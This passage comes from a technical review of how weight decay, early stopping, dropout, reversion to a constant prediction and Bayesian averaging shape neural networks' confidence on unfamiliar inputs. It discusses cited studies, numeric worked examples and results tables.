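τ = 1/(1 − ηλ),

which is slightly above 1. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, τ is only 1.00005, but the effect accumulates over many steps until the gradient balances it. The direct effect is therefore uniform, but decay can still change the order of inputs indirectly, since later gradients depend on the current predictions.

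On the Cora citation network, Huang and colleagues compared changing weight decay in every layer with changing it only in the last. Changing it in every layer improved calibration less and reduced accuracy. They concluded that weight decay affects calibration essentially through the final layer. Their full method reduces final-layer decay and also moves each test node's representation towards the typical one for its predicted class. For a graph attention network with 20 labelled nodes per class, either change alone lowered the expected calibration error on Cora from 15.6% to about 4%, and the two together lowered it to 3.5%.

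Guo and colleagues improved calibration by adding weight decay, while Huang and colleagues improved it by removing weight decay. The two results are compatible if weight decay lowers confidence generally, because lower confidence improves calibration in an overconfident network and worsens it in an underconfident one. Neither result requires weight decay to have a special effect on unfamiliar inputs.

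Very strong weight decay can stop a network from distinguishing between inputs. *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty* (2020) varied the decay rate of networks trained with SGD. Up to a rate of 0.001, stronger decay improved the log-likelihood, while moderate changes had little effect on the error rate. At 0.003, the weights collapsed at about epoch 50 because decay shrank them faster than the gradient could restore them. The paper calls this a trivial solution. A network whose weights are all zero gives the same answer for every input, including its training examples.

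### When decay makes separate runs agree

Disagreement between separately trained networks is another possible sign of ignorance, and weight decay can reduce it.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. In the training data, every string labelled "true" had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, while every string labelled "false" failed both conditions. A network could therefore get every answer right by counting or by checking the nesting. The two rules gave different answers on the out-of-distribution (OOD) strings. For example, ")(" has equal numbers but incorrect nesting, so the counting rule gives "true" and the nesting rule gives "false".

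The networks had one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, no dropout, and a weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. Each of the 18 combinations had 15 runs, with different starting weights and data orders. All runs reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the out-of-distribution strings, most runs followed one of the two rules fairly consistently.

With weight decay, different runs behaved more alike. Some one-layer networks trained without decay judged OOD strings by their first symbol alone, a shortcut they had stopped using on familiar strings. All 60 one-layer networks trained with decay followed the counting rule. Decay also made counting more common in three-layer networks, but in two-layer networks it favoured nesting.

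Li and colleagues measured which rule each network followed, not how confident it was, but their result still fits poorly with the idea of an ignorance prior. The training data support both rules equally, so a model that represented this ambiguity would give ")(" a probability near 50%, or different runs would follow different rules. If decay leads every run to the same rule, averaging the runs cannot reveal that another rule fitted just as well. Which rule the runs share depends on the number of layers, so their agreement is not evidence that the data favour that rule.

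### Early stopping

Training for longer raises confidence on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. Wei and colleagues found that as a network trained on CIFAR-10, the average length of its logit vector increased for both CIFAR-10 images and unfamiliar images from SVHN. Their main experiments used a weight decay of 0.0005 and a dropout rate of 0.3, so ordinary amounts of these regularisers did not prevent large logits. In one example, the network's confidence in its label for an unfamiliar image rounded to 1.0.

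Stopping earlier should therefore lower confidence on both kinds of input. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing Mask*, tested whether it also makes them easier to tell apart by measuring OOD detection throughout training. For a DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier ones, detection on CIFAR-10 was better at about epoch 60 than at epoch 100. Instead of softmax confidence, they used the energy score, which is based on the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Between those epochs, the network became more confident on both familiar and OOD images, and the two sets of scores overlapped more. Detection was also better at an intermediate stage than at the end of training with other architectures, learning-rate schedules and scoring methods.

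Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to atypical training images, which have, for example, an unusual appearance or a cluttered background. The network learns these images late, and fitting them seems to make it more confident on OOD inputs. When they fine-tuned a network on typical and atypical images separately, the effects on OOD detection supported this explanation.

Test loss was still falling and test accuracy still rising after epoch 60, so an ordinary stopping rule, which does not use OOD results, would miss the stage when those results were better. When Zhu and colleagues selected the DenseNet checkpoint by accuracy, the AUROC was 92.75%, compared with 92.72% for the baseline.

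They therefore developed a method that returns a trained network to something like its earlier state. The method randomly removes a small share of the weights, so that the network misclassifies the atypical images, and records the resulting training loss. It then fine-tunes the full network towards that loss, raising the loss whenever it falls below the target. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average FPR95 from 43% to 33% but also lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 92.8%.

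The improvement depended on the kind of shift. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, FPR95 fell from 59% to 46%. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, it stayed at 55%. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs much like those of CIFAR-10 but of different classes, so the method did not help with new objects in a familiar style. When CIFAR-100 was the training set instead, FPR95 fell from 78% to 74%, but AUROC hardly changed and accuracy dropped from 75% to 65%.

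These results are better evidence of a selective effect than those from the weight-decay studies. They also agree with the theory that stopping time can change how inputs rank by confidence while the direction of the weights is still changing. But they do not show that a network stopped early returns to a flat prediction on OOD inputs, and the fine-tuning method is only a substitute for early stopping.

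Other experiments suggest that no single stopping time is best even for familiar inputs. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, ranked test images by the classifier's confidence, rejected those with the lowest confidence and measured the error rate on the rest. On CIFAR-100, the error rate was 29% with no rejections and about 6% after rejecting half the images. To measure the quality of the ranking, they plotted the error rate against the share of images kept and compared the area under the curve with the smallest possible area.

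Geifman and colleagues then repeated the measurement with snapshots of the network from earlier in training. For the 5,000 images with the highest confidence, the ranking was best at around epoch 130, and the final network's ranking was among the worst. For the 5,000 with the lowest confidence, the ranking kept improving until the end of training. The researchers explain that the network learns easy images early, and that later training on hard images disturbs its confidence on the easy ones.

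Their method therefore uses earlier snapshots to estimate confidence for the easier images but keeps the final network's labels. It improved four confidence scores, including those from MC dropout and an ensemble, on four image datasets. Here too, the stopping time affected more than just the scale of the logits. However, the measure concerns mistakes on familiar images, and a network can be confident on an OOD input for different reasons.

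### Dropout

Dropout during training can pull a network towards a constant prediction when there is nothing to learn. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021) observe in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* that if dropout removes each input with probability p, a pattern that depends on k inputs together survives intact with probability (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.5, this probability is 1/2 for a pattern in one input and 1/16 for a pattern that needs four. Dropout therefore slows the learning of patterns that depend on many inputs more than the learning of patterns that depend on few.

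In one experiment, networks with three hidden layers were trained on 1,500 examples, each with 25 random inputs and a target of pure noise. The best possible prediction is the average target, so any variation in the network's output is spurious. Higher dropout rates, on the inputs or the hidden units, reduced this variation, especially the part that depended on combinations of many inputs.

The regulariser clearly causes this effect, which resembles a return to the OCS. The training set also covers the input space thinly, since a 25-dimensional cube has over 33 million corners. But the noise is equally uninformative everywhere, so the experiment cannot show whether dropout would flatten predictions only where data are missing.

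Lengerich and colleagues found that neither weight decay nor early stopping specifically targets combinations of input features. Early stopping reinforces dropout, however, because networks tend to learn simple functions first and dropout further delays the learning of complicated ones.

There is less evidence about dropout with the masks kept on at test time. Gal and Ghahramani found that predictions varied widely for a rotated digit, but they did not compare dropout rates in that example. Geifman and colleagues cite an earlier result in which ordinary softmax confidence was better than MC dropout at deciding which predictions to reject on familiar ImageNet photographs. Neither result shows whether keeping the masks on changes how the dropout rate affects OOD confidence.

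### All three regularisers in one experiment

Zhu and colleagues also varied all three regularisers on CIFAR-10, using the DenseNet and a wide residual network. The table gives the AUROC for OOD detection with the energy score.

| Setting | AUROC, DenseNet | Accuracy, DenseNet | AUROC, wide residual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 92.72% | 93.67% | 87.69% |
| Checkpoint with best accuracy | 92.75% | 93.69% | 88.07% |
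| Weight decay 0.001 | 90.68% | 94.26% | 89.25% |
| Weight decay 0.01 | 90.86% | 92.07% | 89.77% |
| Weight decay 0.1 | 86.78% | 88.53% | 86.97% |
| Dropout rate 0.3 | 90.52% | 90.05% | 89.74% |
| Dropout rate 0.4 | 84.29% | 82.55% | 89.94% |
| Dropout rate 0.5 | 83.29% | 75.31% | 90.09% |

In the DenseNet, every change to weight decay or dropout made detection worse. A dropout rate of 0.5 lowered the AUROC by more than nine percentage points, but it also lowered accuracy by 18 points, so the network had learned much less about the familiar classes. In the wide residual network, the same rate raised the AUROC by 2.4 points without reducing accuracy. Repeated baseline runs varied by only about half a point, so dropout probably improved the ranking of inputs by confidence in that network.

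Whether a regulariser appears to help or harm can also depend on the detection measure. In the wide residual network, selecting the checkpoint by accuracy slightly raised the AUROC but worsened FPR95 from 58% to 68%. The two can disagree because AUROC counts all pairs of inputs, while FPR95 counts only those near a particular threshold.

The baselines already included measures against overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, so the table compares different strengths of regularisation rather than regularised and unregularised networks. It reports detection performance instead of average confidence, so it doesn't show how far confidence fell on either kind of input. It also doesn't test MC dropout, because the energy score uses one set of logits per input.

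Even a weight decay of 0.1 did not make these networks constant, although 0.003 caused the collapse in the 2020 experiment. How much the weights shrink also depends on the learning rate and the form of the penalty. A decay of 0.01 lowered the detection AUROC by 1.9 points in the DenseNet but raised it by 2.1 in the wide residual network. If decay generally made networks default to uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, we would expect the AUROC to change in the same direction in both.

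## Observations of trained networks: predictions that drift to a constant under distribution shift

Neural networks often become less certain on unfamiliar inputs even without being trained to do so. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions tend to move towards one constant, which is often close to the optimal constant solution (OCS). They call this "reversion to the OCS". This closely resembles an ignorance prior, but their experiments do not show that a regulariser causes it.

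### Eight datasets and three losses

Kang and colleagues studied shifts that change the inputs but not the rule for labelling them. A sketch of a dog, for example, should still get the label "dog". They trained convolutional networks on seven image datasets and trained DistilBERT, a small transformer, on product reviews.

| Training data | OOD data | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | The same kinds of images with artificial corruptions | 0.0001 |
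| ImageNet, 200 classes | Sketches and artistic renditions | 0.0001 |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | Clip art, artworks and ordinary photographs | 0 |
| BREEDS living-17 | New subclasses of the same classes | 0.00005 |
| BREEDS non-living-26 | New subclasses of the same classes | 0.00005 |
| Amazon reviews | Misclassified reviews by other users | 0.01 |
| SkinLesionPixels | Skin images from patients in other countries | 0 |
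| UTKFace, faces labelled with ages | Blurred faces | 0 |

To measure how unfamiliar a set of new images was, they trained a linear classifier to tell the new images from the training images, using features from a separate network pretrained on ImageNet. The OOD score is the average probability that this classifier gives to the correct answer on the new images. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. For the reviews, they used a DistilBERT classifier instead.

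The measure of distance between a prediction and the OCS depends on the loss. For cross-entropy, it is the KL divergence of the predicted distribution from the class frequencies. With ten equally common classes, a prediction that gives 0.99 to one class and splits the rest evenly is 2.22 nats from the OCS. If that class gets 0.4 instead, the distance is 0.31 nats, and for a uniform prediction it is zero. Kang and colleagues averaged this distance over each dataset and five training runs. Predictions were generally closer to the OCS on datasets with higher OOD scores.

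The cross-entropy results alone are weak evidence for the OCS specifically. When all K classes are equally common, the distance equals log K minus the entropy of the prediction, so a shorter distance just means higher entropy. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already reported in 2016 that classifiers tend to be less confident on OOD inputs. Logits that shrink to zero would also produce this result.

A network that predicts a Gaussian offers a better test. Its two outputs are a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and its loss on a target y is

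log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ².

The optimal constant solution (OCS) is the mean and standard deviation of the training targets. Suppose the faces in a training set have an average age of 33 years, with a standard deviation of 20. A network might predict 60 ± 5 for a sharp photograph. As the photograph becomes more blurred, reversion to the OCS would move the prediction towards 33 ± 20. If both outputs shrank towards zero instead, the network would move towards predicting an age of zero with no uncertainty.

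Kang and colleagues trained networks that predict a variance on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then rotated the digit 6 and added noise to pictures of automobiles. The predicted variance rose as the shift grew, so the outputs were not simply shrinking. With ordinary squared error, the prediction still drifts towards the average target, but the user can't tell from the output that this has happened.

### How unfamiliar features lose their effect

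In the proposed mechanism, each layer computes Wφ + b, where φ is a vector of features, W is a weight matrix of approximately low rank, and b holds the biases. Training aligns the features of familiar inputs with the few directions that W passes on. The features of out-of-distribution inputs are less aligned with those directions, so Wφ is shorter, and this shrinkage compounds over several layers until the output depends mostly on the biases.

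Kang and colleagues measured each step in a four-layer network for MNIST and a residual network for CIFAR-10. In the later layers, the average squared length of Wφ fell as they increased the rotation or noise, and it fell further with each layer. The share of the features' squared length in the directions to which W responds most also fell. When they set the features at a late layer to zero, so that only the biases contributed, the network's output was close to the OCS. They found the same trends in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

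Suppose the final bias of the scan classifier with 90% healthy training examples gives "healthy" a logit of 2.2, which corresponds to the OCS of 0.9. A familiar scan of a diseased patient lowers that logit by 8, so the probability of "healthy" is 0.003. If an unfamiliar scanner halves the signal at each of four layers, the scan lowers the logit by only 0.5, and the probability of "healthy" rises to 0.85. The prediction has reverted almost completely to the OCS, and the network is now fairly confident of the wrong diagnosis.

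Predictions drift to a constant only when the input lacks familiar features, and adding new features is not enough. For example, a two-class network might have no bias, two final features, and a logit equal to twice the first feature. A familiar input with features (3, 0) gets a confidence of 0.998. An OOD input with features (0, 3) gets 0.5, but one with features (3, 3) still gets 0.998. The last case is like the pressure sensor that read zero throughout training, because the one number that shows the input is unfamiliar doesn't affect the prediction.

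In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) drew the same distinction for methods that use logits to find objects from new classes. They proposed that these methods detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of novel ones. If so, the methods will miss an object from a new class that has enough features of a known one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which a classifier confidently assigns a new category to a similar known one. The trap may also explain why Zhu and colleagues could not make a network trained on CIFAR-10 better at detecting images from the very similar CIFAR-100.

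Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu had already found, in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021), that out-of-distribution images tend to give final feature vectors that are shorter and less well aligned with the weights of any class. The logit of class i is ‖w_i‖‖z‖cos θ_i, where z is the feature vector and θ_i is its angle to the class weights w_i. Halving ‖z‖ therefore halves every logit, just as temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 does. Unlike a fixed temperature, ‖z‖ varies from input to input, so it can lower confidence on some inputs and not others.

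Pearce and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, then fed it about 100 million random patterns to find which ones it classified most confidently. Those patterns were noisy but had visible features of the digits. Random patterns are an easy test, though, since few of them resemble any digit.

They also estimated how much two causes contribute to detection failures. They trained residual networks on each of five image datasets, using the other four as OOD data. Softmax entropy gave an average AUROC of 88.4%. A density model, which scores how common a feature vector is among the training images, gave 92.6% from the same features. They attributed the 4.2-point gap to the softmax, which can be very confident about feature vectors far from the training ones and unsure about familiar but ambiguous images. They attributed the remaining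 7.4 points, up to a perfect score, to OOD images that produce much the same final features as training images. If the density model is accurate, no method that uses only those features could recover those 7.4 points.

Overlap nearly disappeared in networks pretrained on ImageNet, where softmax entropy alone reached 99.5%. But those networks learned different tasks, such as sorting satellite images, flowers and pets, and their OOD data came from the other tasks in the group, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

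### The theorem and its limits

Kang and colleagues also proved a result about feature lengths in a simplified setting. They studied a ReLU network without biases that gradient flow trains to separate two classes, using the exponential loss without a penalty. Every input has length at most 1. The network fits all its training examples and is deeper and wider than another network that also fits them.

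Under such conditions, the work of Lyu and Li implies that the weights approach a fixed direction. That direction satisfies the first-order conditions for fitting the data with the smallest possible weights. The proof goes further and assumes that training finds the true minimum. It then argues that every weight matrix is close to rank one, so each layer has a single direction that matters. If OOD features at some layer have an average component of at most ε in that direction, the average size of the output is at most about

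C₀(ε + C₂^(−1/L) √((L + 1)/L)),

where L is the number of layers and C₀ and C₂ are constants.

This bound is too weak to prove that outputs collapse. For fixed constants, the second term tends to 1 as the network gets deeper, and C₀ is at least 1. The training examples only need outputs of size 1, so the bound allows OOD outputs that are just as large. The proof also omits a factor of √2 in the step meant to show that the matrices are nearly rank one. With that factor restored, a layer could have two equally strong directions. The measurements on trained networks are therefore better evidence for the mechanism than the theorem.

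None of this contradicts the far-field theorem of Hein and colleagues, because the inputs here are limited in length. An unfamiliar input that aligns weakly with the weights gets small logits, but they still grow as the input is scaled up, so the network still becomes certain, but at a larger scale. Pearce and colleagues argue that scaled-up inputs matter little for images, text and audio, whose values have a limited range.

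*Exactness at Inference* reconciles the two findings differently. It associates runaway predictions with regression networks that have few inputs and no normalisation. It says drift to a constant comes from high-dimensional inputs, normalisation layers and the softmax, whose probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. That bound does not prevent overconfidence, because a probability can still approach 1.

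One of its small experiments does show a drift to the bias, but in only one of 15 GELU networks trained to compute x². Every input weight in that network was positive, so all the units switched off for very negative inputs and only the output bias remained. The outputs of the other 14 networks diverged on both sides.

The paper adds that drift to a constant can be more dangerous than divergence, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than an absurd one. This is a real concern for networks trained with squared error, which would output an age of 33 with no measure of uncertainty. It applies less to a network that also outputs a standard deviation of 20 years.

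Kang and colleagues also add a single bias b to the output and show that its eventual sign depends on the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the margin points, the training examples closest to the class boundary. If the margin points have the same mix of classes as the whole training set, the sign of b agrees with the OCS. But without a penalty b keeps growing, so with a 90% majority among the margin points, the default prediction would approach certainty instead of 0.9. Weight decay on the bias or a limit on training time would keep b finite, which could help keep the default moderate, although Kang and colleagues did not test this.

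### What weight decay may contribute

Weight decay is not necessary for reversion to the OCS. The networks for OfficeHome, SkinLesionPixels and UTKFace were trained without it, and their predictions still tended to move toward the OCS. Kang and colleagues never trained the same network with different amounts of any regulariser, so their study cannot show whether weight decay strengthens the effect. Comparing results across datasets cannot show this either, because the architecture, optimiser and type of shift vary along with the weight decay.

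There is a theoretical reason to expect some influence. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, proved that SGD with weight decay pushes weight matrices towards low rank. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is a column vector times a row vector, which has rank 1. The gradient from a batch of B examples therefore has rank at most B. If μ is the learning rate and the penalty is λ‖W‖², each step multiplies the old weights by 1 − 2μλ before it adds the new gradient. After n steps,

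W_T = (1 − 2μλ)^n W_(T−n) + (a weighted sum of n batch gradients).

The first term fades and the second has rank at most nB. Provided that the length of W settles down, W is eventually within a relative distance ε of some matrix with rank at most

B log(2/ε) / (2μλ).

This argument requires no assumptions about the data, but the bound is very loose. With B = 128, μ = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and ε = 0.01, it allows a rank of 6.8 million, far more than the width of any ordinary layer. To get a bound below the width, Galanti and colleagues used a layer of 10,000 units, batches of six and a weight decay of 0.008, and ε still had to be at least 0.3. *Towards Better Generalization* (2024) reports a stronger bound for SGD with conventional weight decay.

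Their experiments are more informative. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs and counted the singular values (how strongly a matrix scales its input in different directions) above a thousandth of the largest. Stronger weight decay, higher learning rates and smaller batches all lowered this count. Without weight decay, batch size had almost no effect on the count. They take this as evidence that the low-rank bias depends on weight decay. They found similar results for other architectures, including a small vision transformer.

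Galanti and colleagues did not test OOD inputs, so the link from lower rank to lower confidence remains a conjecture. Kang and colleagues prove that networks reach low rank without weight decay, but only in the limit of endless training. Ordinary training stops well before that limit, so weight decay may determine how low the rank gets. Early stopping should keep the rank higher, because it leaves more of the random starting weights in place, and a random starting matrix has full rank.

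Even if weight decay lowers the rank, it could raise or lower confidence. A lower-rank matrix responds less to features such as (0, 3) in the earlier example, which lowers confidence. But it also responds less to the second feature in (3, 3), which might otherwise have indicated that the input was unusual, and this could raise confidence. Zhu and colleagues found that the same decay improved OOD detection in one architecture and harmed it in another. These mixed results fit this explanation better than the idea that weight decay generally makes networks less certain.

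### Failures and weak points

Adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to mislead a particular network, reverse the pattern. Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits in this way with a standard method that follows the gradient of the loss. The altered digits had a higher OOD score than the originals, but their predictions were further from the OCS and their features were longer in every layer. This is probably because the method searches for changes to which the weights respond strongly.

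Some accidental changes have the same effect. The age predictor for UTKFace drifted towards the OCS when Kang and colleagues blurred the faces, but moved away from it when they added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. The noise made the feature vectors longer and raised the predicted ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Blur removes that texture and impulse noise adds it, so the direction depends on whether a shift removes or imitates the learned features. A user would need to know the kind of shift in advance to predict whether the network's predictions will move towards the OCS.

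The design also makes some of the positive results hard to interpret. For the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the misclassified OOD reviews to amplify the shift. But selecting misclassified inputs lowers average confidence even without a shift. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives half its inputs a confidence of 0.95 and the other half 0.6. Its average confidence is 0.78 on all inputs but 0.64 on the ones it misclassifies. The text result, the only one outside images, therefore needs a control that keeps only the misclassified in-distribution reviews.

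Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the OOD score measures how easily a classifier can tell two datasets apart, which may not match how difficult the new inputs are. If the evaluation set contained only the training photographs taken at night, the score would be high even though the network had been trained on every picture. They also note that the distance to the OCS is informative only when the datasets have similar label frequencies. Because that distance is an average, it could shrink while many individual images still received near-certain predictions.

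### When the default is cautious

The loss determines whether the OCS is a safe answer. Kang and colleagues showed this with selective classification, in which the system may abstain. A correct label scored 1, a wrong label scored −4 and abstaining scored 0.

They trained one network with squared error to predict the reward of each option, then chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. The average reward for abstaining is 0, so a network that reverts to the OCS abstains. Because "abstain" is never the correct label for a standard classifier trained with cross-entropy, that classifier keeps naming a class however uncertain it becomes.

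On CIFAR-10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets, the reward predictor and the classifier earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the shift increased, the reward predictor abstained more often and outperformed the classifier by a growing margin. Its rewards came fairly close to those of an "oracle", a classifier that was temperature-scaled on the OOD data and abstained when its confidence fell below the best threshold.

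The experiment left out a useful comparison with a standard classifier that abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.8. With these rewards, the expected reward for guessing is p − 4(1 − p), where p is the probability of being right, and this is positive only when p is above 0.8. Applying this rule requires no OOD data. The large gap between the two tested methods partly reflects their different decision rules, and it does not show that training on rewards produces better uncertainty estimates.

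With other rewards, the default would be to guess rather than abstain. If the penalty for a wrong label were only 0.1, guessing among ten classes would earn 0.01 on average, so a model that reverted to the OCS would guess. Unequal class frequencies can have the same effect under the original rewards. For the scan classifier, answering "healthy" earns an average of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on the training data, compared with 0 for abstaining. If its reward predictions reverted to the OCS on an unfamiliar scan, it would label the patient healthy.

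### Hedged answers in language models

A later study with the same first author found a similar default in fine-tuned language models, but with a different source. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small model by current standards. They called a question unfamiliar if the pretrained model did badly on it when given only a few examples of the task. During fine-tuning, the model can learn to answer familiar questions using what it learned in pretraining. For unfamiliar ones, it can still lower the loss by making the best single guess for the whole group. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that the model falls back on the same guess when given new unfamiliar questions.

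This guess is an OCS for the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples alone. Kang and colleagues tested whether those examples determine the guess by changing only the examples' labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with options A to D, one model was trained on examples whose correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. For a second model, the correct answers to the unfamiliar examples were always B or C, in equal numbers. As test questions became more unfamiliar, the first model's predictions approached an even split over all four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

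The next experiment used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. A model trained on true answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with "I don't know" as the label for unfamiliar questions, gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. A third model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen questions, and it gave that reply about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. The models' replies to unfamiliar questions therefore depended more on which training questions were labelled "I don't know" than on how many were.

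Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own answers, gave the same pattern. In both versions, the reward was 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options averaged −1.75. The models increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also received −3, and increasingly abstained when it received 0.

These experiments give better evidence of a cause than the earlier study of image classifiers, because only the supervision changed. They show that labels and rewards can set the default prediction, but they did not vary weight decay, dropout or training time. The default is also not always cautious. Kang and colleagues trained reward models, which score another model's answers, on data in which every unfamiliar answer was correct. These models increasingly predicted the full reward for unfamiliar answers, whether or not the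 answers were true. When every unfamiliar training answer was wrong, the predictions moved towards zero.

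## Theory of Bayesian averaging, ensembles and explicit training for ignorance

Training with an L2 penalty produces a single setting of the weights, and a ReLU classifier with those weights becomes certain as inputs move outward along almost any ray. Bayesian averaging starts from the Gaussian prior that the L2 penalty implies, but it averages the predictions of many settings of the weights, including some that give the opposite answer. This can keep confidence below 1 far from the data, although it doesn't make confidence fall with distance. Ensembles get a similar effect by training from different random starting weights, and some other methods build the desired uncertainty directly into the loss or the architecture.

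### How averaging caps confidence

Suppose that the logit for "plus" is uncertain at some input, with a Gaussian distribution of mean m and variance v. The average probability of "plus" is then approximately

σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This formula, the probit approximation, works like temperature scaling with a different temperature for each input. It never changes the sign of m, so the predicted label stays the same.

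In a ReLU network, the features that enter the last layer eventually grow in proportion to the input. If the last layer's weights are random, doubling the features doubles m and multiplies v by four. Once v is large, m/√v therefore stops changing. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, used this to prove that the confidence of a two-class network far along any ray is at most

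σ(‖μ‖ / √(πν/8)),

where μ is the mean of the last-layer weights and ν is their smallest variance in any direction. They proved a similar bound for networks with random weights in every layer, but randomness in the last layer is enough.

The Gaussian comes from the Laplace approximation, which requires no retraining. It centres the Gaussian on the MAP estimate and sets the variance to the inverse of the curvature of the penalised loss at that point. In the two-point example with λ = 0.2, the MAP weight is 1.63 and the curvature is 2 × 0.84 × 0.16 + 0.2, or about 0.47, so the variance is 2.11. The last column of the table comes from numerical integration over the exact posterior.

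| Input x | Single penalised fit | Laplace with probit | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1 − 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

At x = 1,000, nearly every weight gives one class a probability close to 1, so the averaged confidence is the probability that the weight is positive. The exact posterior still gives negative weights a probability of 9%, even though they misclassify both training points, whereas the penalised fit excludes them.

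A stronger penalty lowers the cap. Under the exact posterior, the confidence far from the data is 0.98 for λ = 0.02 and 0.74 for λ = 2. But the stronger penalty also lowers the confidence at the training points to 0.59. The Laplace approximation is poor when the prior is weak. For λ = 0.02, it gives a far-away confidence of 0.83 instead of 0.98.

Kristiadi and colleagues also analysed what happens if the trained weights stay fixed and only the prior variance changes. As the variance approaches zero, confidence returns to that of the single fit. As the variance grows, confidence falls only to a limit, and it falls on familiar inputs too. In the two-point example, even an infinite prior variance leaves confidence at 0.80 far from the data, and confidence at the training points drops to 0.74.

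Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance after training, favouring values that gave high confidence on validation images and low confidence on uniform noise. The results therefore reflect some explicit tuning for ignorance as well as averaging. On noise images scaled up 100 times, ordinary two-class networks averaged at least 98.8% confidence, compared with 51% to 68% for the last-layer Laplace approximation. The approximation also lowered average confidence on familiar images, for example from 99.9% to 79.4% on a pair of MNIST digits.

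The theorem covers only two-class problems, and results with more classes were less consistent. With all ten MNIST digits and noise scaled up 2,000 times, the last-layer method still gave 99.9% confidence. A Laplace approximation over all layers lowered this to 56%. On the other three datasets, the last-layer method worked well, with confidence between 6% and 28%.

### Why a cap is not ignorance

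In the two-point example, averaged confidence rises from 0.77 at the training points to 0.86 far away, so ranking inputs by confidence still makes an input of 1,000 seem more familiar than the training data. With 100 copies of each training point, the Laplace cap on confidence rises to 0.9999. High confidence far away is correct under the model's assumptions, because if the logit is wx everywhere, examples at x = 1 also determine the label at x = 1,000.

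Averaging does better in a direction about which the training data provide no information. If the classifier has a second feature that is zero throughout training, that feature's weight keeps its prior variance, 1/λ = 5. At (1, 1000), the averaged confidence is 0.50, compared with 0.84 for the penalised fit. Here averaging does change how inputs rank by confidence, and the unfamiliar input moves to the bottom.

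To get the same result along every ray, the variance has to grow faster than the square of the distance. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, achieve this by adding infinitely many random ReLU units, with their kinks spaced evenly outwards from the origin. A unit with its kink at c adds an amount proportional to (x − c)² to the variance at x, and an input further out has passed more kinks. Adding up their contributions gives

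∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = x³/3.

The mean logit still grows only in proportion to x, so m/√v shrinks like 1/√x and the averaged confidence tends to 0.5. Adding x³/3 to the Laplace variance in the two-point example gives a confidence of 0.76 at x = 1, 0.75 at x = 10, 0.61 at x = 100 and 0.54 at x = 1,000. Using a linearised network and a version of the probit approximation, Kristiadi and colleagues proved that with K classes, every class probability tends to 1/K.

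The method can be added to a trained network because the extra variance is negligible near the origin, where the data lie after centring. But this variance depends on distance from the origin, so the method adds almost none in a gap between two clusters on either side of the origin. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also apply it to the network's hidden features, where an unfamiliar image may lie further from the training data than it does in pixel space.

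The benefit for ordinary images depends on how one tunes the scale of the added variance. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Kristiadi and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 29.8% with the last-layer Laplace approximation. Adding the infinite features and tuning their scale on familiar validation images barely changed this (29.6%). Tuning on synthetic noise images as well lowered it to 24.2% but slightly worsened calibration on familiar images. They explain that one scale per layer cannot give high variance to unfamiliar images and low variance to training images that lie close to them.

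### When keeping the prior does harm

The prior variance that makes a Bayesian network uncertain in directions where the training data don't vary can also make its predictions much less accurate. Izmailov and colleagues proved that if all the training inputs satisfy a linear equation, the posterior for the corresponding combination of first-layer weights equals the prior. If a pixel is black in every training image, for example, the weights attached to it are random draws from the prior. When that pixel isn't black in a new image, each sampled network adds a different random amount to its hidden units.

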